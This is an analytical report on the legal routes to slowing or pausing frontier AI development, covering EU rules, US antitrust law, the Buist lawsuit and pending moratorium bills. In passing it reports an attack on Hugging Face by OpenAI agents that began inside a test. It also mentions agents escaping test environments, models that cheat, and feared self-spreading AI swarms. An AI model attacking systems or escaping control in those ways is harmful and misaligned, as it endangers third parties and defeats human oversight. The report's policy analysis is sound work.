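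The leaders discussed international cooperation on the safety of advanced systems, but António Costa, who chairs their meetings, announced no agreement on the pace of development. He said that Europe's experience with the AI Act equipped it to help shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). Much of the discussion was about money. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reported von der Leyen's estimate that "tech sovereignty" would need at least €500 billion of investment, and said that Europe was mobilising about €30 billion for seven large computing centres. The leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027.

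At the end of November, von der Leyen said that Europe might be behind in building frontier models and that "we need to speed up here", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. The new computing centres would let companies train advanced models in Europe. This fits awkwardly with her September speech, though she can hold both positions if she wants the leading developers to slow down while Europe catches up. She had also said in September that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to benefit most from it. American laboratories might still be reluctant to accept European help in slowing down while she is funding their competitors' efforts to speed up.

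### Binding rules with movable dates

People who think binding law makes a moratorium unnecessary can find some support in what happened after July 2025. That month, the heads of dozens of Europe's largest companies asked for the law to be delayed, and at least two governments were inclined to agree. The duties for general-purpose models still began on time a month later, and changing the other dates took a formal amendment and more than a year. A company that has promised to pause under certain conditions can drop that promise much faster.

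The dates did move, however. In 2024, the Act was already in force, and its rules were due to protect job applicants from faulty hiring systems by August 2026. Lawmakers postponed those rules less than a week before companies had to obey them. An adopted law with a future start date is therefore weaker evidence that a problem is under control than a duty that already applies, and anyone who cites the AI Act against a moratorium should say which of its duties they mean.

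Even so, the postponement is not an argument for halting AI training. The delayed rules concern uses such as hiring and policing, and companies could keep using existing systems for both during a training freeze. A statutory moratorium would also have a start date and conditions for ending it, and companies would have at least as much reason to lobby against those. A voluntary slowdown of the kind von der Leyen endorsed would last only as long as the companies wanted it to.

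The stronger argument for going beyond the Act is what it leaves out. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who helped write its 2023 requests to the Act's negotiators, welcomed von der Leyen's directness about the risks. But he told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still had no firm limits that AI must not cross, no independent testing of the strongest models, and no convincing plan for a system that nobody could show to be under meaningful human control. The Commission's power to evaluate models partly addresses the lack of independent testing, but withdrawing an uncontrolled system from the European market would not stop it from running elsewhere.

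## A coordinated slowdown under competition law

Unlike the laws in the earlier cases, competition law might stop an AI company from slowing down if it agrees with its rivals to do so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recognised this difficulty when he proposed on 12 September 2026 that AI companies coordinate the pace of their progress. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic and three of its competitors, alleging that the companies had already made an illegal agreement.

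### What Amodei proposed

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies now use it to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

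His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
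- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

He wrote, "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 he believed even an extra year or two, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the risk.

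In competition law, the difference between slowing AI development and halting it matters less than one might expect. Suppose four companies would each double the computing power of their largest training runs every six months, but they agree to double it only once a year. After two years, each trains with 4 times the original amount instead of 16. Their training runs still grow, but the companies have agreed to offer less than they would have as rivals.

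Only the second step requires competitors to agree. Holland & Knight suggest competitors could set checkpoints, so that a model able to exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer developed it further. They could also limit training compute, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei conceded that limits on such inputs may be "gameable", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*.

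He wrote in a footnote that some coordination would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". He thought the government could stay out of the discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, read this as a request for permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. But permission to discuss limits would not obviously cover a resulting agreement, which the second step requires.

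Amodei's first preference was for the government to regulate every American frontier company. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes him calling this the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Regulation would also avoid most of the competition-law problem, because companies that obey a statute do not need to agree with one another.

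### The July petition and the rivals' replies

The idea had been circulating for some weeks. At the end of July, employees of several frontier laboratories, some of them senior, published the petition "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei linked to when he used the phrase. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They also wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace", as quoted in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief.

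80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that every week a company holds back, a rival may release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

Amodei's rivals answered him within hours. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", said that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, and promised to give independent evaluators the same access as Anthropic (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, was more guarded, saying that the details needed working through but that the "direction is correct for meeting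 this critical moment" (Das, 2026, *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*).

On 14 September Altman added that OpenAI did not intend to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

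None of these replies includes a limit on training. Altman's only specific promise was to admit evaluators, which a company can do without making an agreement with a competitor.

### How Section 1 works

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court has long read the section to cover only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must prove a claim in several stages.

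The first requirement is an agreement between independent parties, though they don't have to sign anything. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all of them as recipients, and the distributors then adopted the terms it proposed. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement among the distributors without proof that they had spoken to each other. But competitors don't break the law merely by behaving alike, as four laboratories might if the same accident frightened each of them into slowing down in the same month. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must plead facts that make an actual agreement plausible.

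If there is an agreement, the court decides how closely to examine it. Some kinds are illegal in themselves, or "per se", including price fixing, dividing up markets and "naked" output restrictions, which are agreements to produce less that serve no wider joint project. Judges do not ask whether such an agreement harmed anyone, and the Justice Department can prosecute it as a crime. Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement once a court puts it in this category.

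Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". As the Supreme Court described it in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it benefits competition, and the plaintiff can reply that they could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

A restriction can also escape automatic condemnation if it is "ancillary", meaning that it supports a lawful collaboration and is reasonably necessary to it. For example, two laboratories might build a set of tests for dangerous capabilities and promise not to train their models on the questions. The promise limits what each company may do, but the tests would be useless without it. A promise to delay their next models by six months would be much harder to defend as ancillary, because the tests work equally well on models released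 on schedule.

(Holland & Knight attribute to *Professional Engineers* the remark that output restrictions are "paradigmatic examples" of what the Act prohibits. It comes from *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football. The difference matters slightly, because in the football case the Court applied the rule of reason to an output limit, on the ground that a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some things. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which had imposed the limit, lost anyway, and AI companies can build models without one another.)

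### Safety as a defence

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the hardest precedent for a pacing agreement to overcome. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would push engineers into cheap and careless work that endangered the public. Without assessing whether this was true, the Supreme Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that defendants could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was unreasonable.

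Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom that makes the risks of AI worse, and that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This fairly describes why companies need to slow down together, but it could also describe the appeal of a cartel.

A good cause has not helped other defendants either. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, DC, agreed to stop taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court treated the boycott as illegal in itself, even though better pay might well have improved their clients' defence.

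The companies could argue that their agreement is narrower than the one in *Professional Engineers*. The engineers had suppressed price competition on every job, however safe, while a rule against releasing models that fail one particular test would leave laboratories free to compete on everything else. The companies could also argue that customers buy more of a product they trust, which is a kind of benefit to competition that the rule of reason allows. This argument works better for ordinary reliability than for the dangers that worry Amodei most, such as a botnet that takes over the internet, because many of the victims would not be customers. Harm to outsiders is a good reason to regulate, but *Professional Engineers* seems to leave such regulation to Congress.

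No court has applied these precedents to a danger on the scale that Amodei describes. The reasoning in *Professional Engineers* does not depend on how many people might die, but judges might still take that into account.

### What the research act protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which began as a 1984 law to encourage joint research, gives some antitrust protection to companies that collaborate. Courts must judge a joint research venture under the rule of reason rather than treat it as illegal per se. If the participants notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission in time, a plaintiff who wins a suit over the notified conduct recovers only actual damages, not the usual triple damages.

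Holland & Knight call this partial protection, but it may not protect a slowdown at all. The Act's definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict the participants' other research, unless the restriction is reasonably required to protect the venture's confidential information. Anthropic and OpenAI could get the Act's benefits for a joint laboratory that studies deception in AI models, but not for an added promise to train their own models more slowly.

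The Act also covers organisations that develop technical standards, but it does not give the same cover to the companies that take part in them.

### Four ways to slow down

| Arrangement | Do rivals agree to restrain themselves? | Likely result under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One company pauses alone | No | Lawful |
| Rivals share safety tests | Only as far as the tests require | Rule of reason; probably lawful if they stick to safety information |
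| Rivals cap training compute | Yes | Serious risk that a court finds it illegal in itself |
| Companies jointly ask Congress for a moratorium | No, if they keep competing until Congress acts | Protected lobbying |

Anthropic has since slowed down on its own. In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic also bars any new model that advances the frontier from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work.

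Section 1 does not apply to a decision that one company makes alone, although directors who approve it may still have to answer to shareholders. Announcing the decision carries a small risk, because the FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with stock analysts to suggest how a price war might end. Amodei described Anthropic's measures "in the hope that they'll be useful to others". Publishing safety measures is very different from what Valassis did, but a company would be wise not to say that it will keep waiting only if its rivals do.

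Sharing safety tests is the easiest kind of cooperation to defend. Companies could exchange methods for catching a model that cheats, or details of how agents escaped from a test environment, and each would still decide for itself what to build. The risk is that a test report could also reveal how capable a rival's unreleased model is and when it will launch, which would show a company how much time it has to spare. For the same reason, an evaluator with staff inside several companies would need to keep each company's plans from the others.

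Competition law and the safety argument conflict most directly over a cap on training compute. Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, so companies that wanted a checkable limit would probably have to cap an input such as computing power. But computing power is also one of the main things they compete with, and a cap on it would hold back harmless improvements along with dangerous ones. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment, but monitoring would make the legal problem worse, because a cartel lasts longer when its members can check that nobody is cheating. The companies could argue that the cap was ancillary to a joint safety programme, but they would need to show why the programme could not work without it.

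AI companies have much more freedom when they lobby. In *Noerr* (1961), railway companies had campaigned together for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, and the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply, even though they aimed to harm competitors. AI companies could therefore ask Congress together for a moratorium on all large training runs. This protection does not extend to a joint boycott meant to force the government to act. The Washington lawyers were free to campaign for higher fees, but not to stop work together until the city raised them. AI companies likewise could not agree to stop training until Congress passed the law they wanted.

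The 2023 open letter asked laboratories to arrange a pause among themselves, with a government moratorium as the fallback. American competition law is more favourable to a government moratorium than to a pause arranged among competing laboratories.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

The case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, began on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The four plaintiffs, who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They want to represent every individual in the United States who has bought a subscription to these services since 12 September, according to Arab48.

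The plaintiffs allege an agreement that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They also trace the coordination to the July petition. They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Stan found that every fact in the complaint comes from a press report or a named executive's public statement.

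The plaintiffs say that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They seek triple damages and an order barring the four companies from setting joint limits on the pace of development, computing power, training or release dates. Each company could still choose its own safety measures.

The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between the biggest companies control its safety. Financial Express' *AI antitrust lawsuit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to one company slowing down alone, or to the companies asking the government for safety rules or an antitrust exemption. Their position, which is close to the holding in *Professional Engineers*, is that the companies may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", a line quoted in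 CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

Their argument there is stronger than their evidence that an agreement exists. Amodei proposed several steps and said that some would need the government's help. Musk endorsed the essay in three words, and Hassabis said that the details still needed work. It is unclear what limit any of them accepted, or what would count as breaking it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Those releases do not look like restraint, although they don't rule out a secret slowdown, since Google might otherwise have released more.

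The plaintiffs cite the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk. The companies can reply that a company asking for permission has probably not gone ahead yet. Altman's remark about not waiting for an exemption seems more damaging, but in the fuller quotation from the Associated Press he was talking about a federal framework for "consistent safety requirements" and giving people confidence in AI. He did not say that OpenAI would start slowing down with its rivals. Lehane's statement may be the most useful to the plaintiffs because it confirms private contact among three of the four defendants, and the case could depend on what they discussed in those weeks.

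The plaintiffs may also have difficulty proving damages, because they sued six days after the essay, when any loss from slower improvements would have been tiny. The injunction they seek is a greater threat to a coordinated slowdown than damages are.

So far the court has dealt with procedure. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused the separation. As of early December, the court does not appear to have ruled on whether the companies made an agreement, or whether it was illegal.

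The same four companies are also being sued for going too fast. On 12 November, nonprofit groups asked a California state court to make them and Meta freeze the development of advanced AI that could escape human control, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026). Both sets of plaintiffs could win, because the companies could obey a court-ordered freeze without any agreement among themselves. A settlement would be riskier. If all five companies ended the state case by promising one another the same slowdown, their subscribers could argue that the promise was a new restraint of trade.

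### The argument over an exemption

Congress can exempt an activity from antitrust law, but it has not done so for a coordinated slowdown of AI development. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have asked whether even a narrow waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

Most antitrust specialists who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, also opposed an exemption. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which published their answers anonymously in November, found that the most common view was to refuse a statutory exemption but welcome guidance from the agencies. One contributor said that industries had long used safety as a cover for standards that suppress competition. Another thought that a standards organisation could handle the safety problems under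 existing law. A third wanted regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already proved that their incentives did not protect the public.

The contributors disagreed about whether existing law was flexible enough. Several trusted the rule of reason to separate real safety cooperation from a cartel. One objected that this invites judges and agencies to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids, and that they would soon weigh other social goals too. That contributor preferred guidance to legislation because an agency can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. At least one accepted that explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance, and feared a slippery slope without either.

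The guidance they had in mind includes the Justice Department's business review letters, in which it tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such guidance would help companies that fear government action, but it would not stop private plaintiffs like the four in *Buist*, who can sue without the department's permission. The best argument for a statute is that a company that agrees with rivals to cap its training faces triple damages if it misjudges the law, and a letter from officials cannot remove that risk.

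The Defense Production Act may give the executive branch a stronger tool. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence, and officials used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate. The plaintiffs' advice to go to the government is legally sound, but this route would require an administration that wanted the agreement, and this one was not receptive. The Associated Press reported that President Trump rejected the industry leaders' calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". The New Indian Express reported that he also called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

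Other critics object to the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic would gain by accepting a burden voluntarily and then having governments impose it on its competitors. The American Conservative similarly complains about costs that only large, established companies can bear.

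Critics use "cartel" to describe two different things. Rivals that agree to hold back their products may be breaking the law, but rivals that persuade Congress to impose rules that suit them are almost certainly acting lawfully, however selfish their reasons, and it is up to legislators and voters to refuse them. An antitrust exemption would combine the two, since Congress would be allowing private companies to decide together how fast to develop AI. A statute that set the pace itself would leave that decision with a public body. Amodei's preference for regulation therefore answers part of the cartel charge, but not the objection that large companies will help to write the rules.

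### European competition law

US permission for a coordinated slowdown would not protect the companies in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement to slow AI progress fits that wording even more closely than it fits the Sherman Act's.

In 2021 the Commission applied the ban on agreements that limit technical development to German carmakers. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had all developed systems that clean diesel exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills, and so avoided competing to clean emissions better than the law required. They had not fixed prices, but the Commission still fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of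 about €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. American prosecutors had brought a comparable case in 1969, accusing carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and settled it.

AI companies could argue that the carmakers held back a technology that protected people, while a pacing agreement would hold back one that might hurt them. The difference could matter under Article 101(3), which exempts an agreement that improves production or promotes technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit. The agreement must also restrict competition no more than necessary and leave real competition in the market. A pact that included every leading laboratory would have difficulty meeting the last condition, and one that left some out might not slow the development of the most advanced AI.

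The companies would have to judge for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and its only soft safe harbour for standards agreed among competitors covers sustainability, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission can still say informally what it considers harmless. In the emissions case, it told the carmakers that they could standardise the filler neck of the AdBlue tank and develop dosing software together. Shared safety tests might get similar treatment. A joint limit on training looks more like the carmakers' agreement over the tanks themselves. When von der Leyen supported pacing in September, she did not promise that her competition officials would not act against it.

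## Moratorium proposals, pending bills and state laws in the United States

American competition law makes it risky for AI companies to agree on a slowdown, but it does not stop a legislature from imposing one. Several members of Congress have proposed a halt, and three larger regulatory proposals would let the federal government block dangerous models. None of these was law in early December 2026, so for now any halt would have to rely on general law, a few state statutes and some improvised federal powers.

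### What already binds developers

Ben Rossen, a lawyer for OpenAI, objects to the idea that AI is largely unregulated. "There's consumer protection law, tort law, product liability law", he told a policy retreat (Duball, 2025, *Navigate 2025*). These laws do apply to AI companies. Tort law lets people sue those who wrongfully harmed them, product liability law covers defective goods, and consumer protection agencies can act against deceptive or unfair business practices.

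These laws mostly apply once someone has been harmed or is about to be. A court can order a company to stop an activity, but whoever seeks the order must show that the activity is unlawful, and training a very capable model is not unlawful in itself. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The case may show how far existing law covers harm caused by an unreleased model.

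California, New York and Illinois have gone further with laws for frontier developers.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties, but the statute gives no official the power to stop a training run or block a release.

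New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It follows the Californian model, with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like the Californian law, it does not let an official halt training or release.

The legislatures of California and New York had both voted for stronger measures. New York's passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that prohibition before signing the bill. California's passed a similar ban in 2024 in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The publication requirements survived, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on having developers implement and publish their own safety frameworks.

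President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, and Anthropic withdrew both from all users. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu complained that the department had to "awkwardly use an export law". The government can therefore sometimes get a model withdrawn under existing law, but these controls restricted who could use the models, and Anthropic could continue training their successors.

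In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### The Sanders bill

On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for "an immediate PAUSE on advanced AI development" and a permanent ban on superintelligence, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. On 23 September, he and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which includes both measures.

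The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) defines as legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

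With penalties like these, the definition of superintelligence matters a lot, and the sponsors have given more than one. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive performance "across most domains". Both add a second test, whether the system could disempower humanity.

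The difference in wording could decide whether the ban covers models already in use. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, a model that company president Greg Brockman said could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. A prosecutor using the looser wording might argue that such a model was already illegal. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so wrongly classifying a model would be a serious mistake.

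Another weakness is that ending the pause depends on the executive branch building a department and writing rules. A president who wanted the pause to end could quickly publish weak rules, and one who was slow could prolong it for years without any finding that AI was dangerous. Congress could reduce both problems by setting a deadline and specifying what the rules must contain.

The Rundown AI's *Sanders takes his global AI pause proposal to Fox News* made a related criticism, that the international pause Sanders also wants leaves open how governments would define, enforce and eventually lift it. The bill is more specific about domestic enforcement, providing for penalties and an agency.

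The bill would add to existing law. Consumer protection and tort law would still cover the models already in use, and a company could obey SB 53 while its training runs were paused. The pause is meant to last until regulation is ready, whereas some critics of the 2023 letter treated regulation as an alternative to a moratorium. Irreplaceable, a new campaign group, wants a halt to all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, similarly told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow Congress enough time to write good legislation.

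In March, Sanders had proposed a more indirect halt through his bill S. 4214, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI's dangers. Companies could still train models in existing data centres, so the bill would slow progress only gradually. It would also affect harmless uses of computing. Most Democrats whom reporters asked about a data centre moratorium rejected it at first, but by August candidates across the political spectrum wanted state-level pauses, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). In November, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters often object to data centres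 over electricity and water, so these votes don't necessarily show support for a halt to AI research.

### Khanna's demand to stop self-improving AI

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, responded to Amodei's essay in a video on 12 September, saying, "We need to stop, ban, self-improving AI", according to Common Dreams. In the accompanying post, he wrote "pause" rather than "ban". He also asked for civil and criminal liability for those who create AI that does illegal things.

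Khanna's proposed halt is narrower than Sanders's, since a company could train larger models as long as people did the research. It would also be harder to enforce. AI systems already write code and run experiments at the leading companies, so a law would have to define how much of this counts as self-improvement. Measuring a training run's computing power is easier than judging whether an engineer or a model had the idea for it.

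Khanna's liability proposal would extend existing law, so his position is more compatible with Rossen's than it first appears. Rossen says tort law already applies to AI. Khanna wants developers to pay, or face prosecution, when a model does something illegal that nobody at the company told it to do. Such cases are hard to prosecute under ordinary criminal law because guilt usually depends on what the accused person intended or knew.

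### The three federal proposals

Members of Congress had put forward three broader proposals by early December. Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, had revised her FRONTIER Act. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service. Maloy is a Republican, and the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties.

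None of the three bills is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce regulator, relying on independent verification organisations | Commerce regulator, relying on independent verification organisations | Commerce Secretary, relying on government evaluators inside the companies |
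| What triggers a block | A finding that a model is dangerous; no binding federal safety standards | Lack of approval | Unacceptable danger; emergency orders for a "serious and immediate danger" |
| Training or release | Mainly release, as far as is known | Release | Release, internal use and the pace of development |
| When it starts | Unclear | Unclear | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
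| State law | Stronger state laws survive; weaker ones give way | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |

Under MONITOR's licensing system, developers would have to wait for permission to release a model, whereas at present they may release one unless someone finds a legal reason to stop them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, developers would at least have a statute to consult, which they lacked when the Commerce Department acted in June.

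FRONTIER is the least prescriptive. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), as introduced in July, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition includes risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it recognises that a model can be dangerous before its release. That recognition does not by itself let an official halt the training run that creates the risk.

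Only SAFE would regulate the speed of development directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on the inputs used to develop frontier models. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research, which is close to what Khanna wants. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

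In theory, a regulator could set a bound on growth so low that progress nearly stopped. A company would then have a strong argument that the regulator had imposed a moratorium when Congress had only authorised it to slow development. Campaigners who want the regulator to have the power to halt all frontier training would do better to seek a bill that grants it explicitly.

The emergency power is clearer, since the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls it "targeted" authority to stop dangerous models. It is better suited to an incident like the one at Hugging Face than to a general halt.

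Hashim and colleagues think SAFE's biggest problem is its delay. If the president signed it in February 2027, most of it would take effect in August 2028. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks AI could begin doing essentially all the work of building its successors as soon as the summer of 2027. His estimate may be years too early. But if he is even roughly right, the limits on self-improvement would take effect after it had begun, and only the emergency orders would be available in time.

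### Narrower bills and the companies' own drafts

Some other bills contain real stopping powers but would apply in fewer situations.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, because the breach began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model.

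The American AI Security Act would require developers to submit certain models to the National Security Agency before release. The agency would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more, so the review could halt a release for at most 60 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

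A third bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would track how far AI systems are automating AI research, without restricting that work. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to the July petition signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. A later law on self-improvement would need these measurements.

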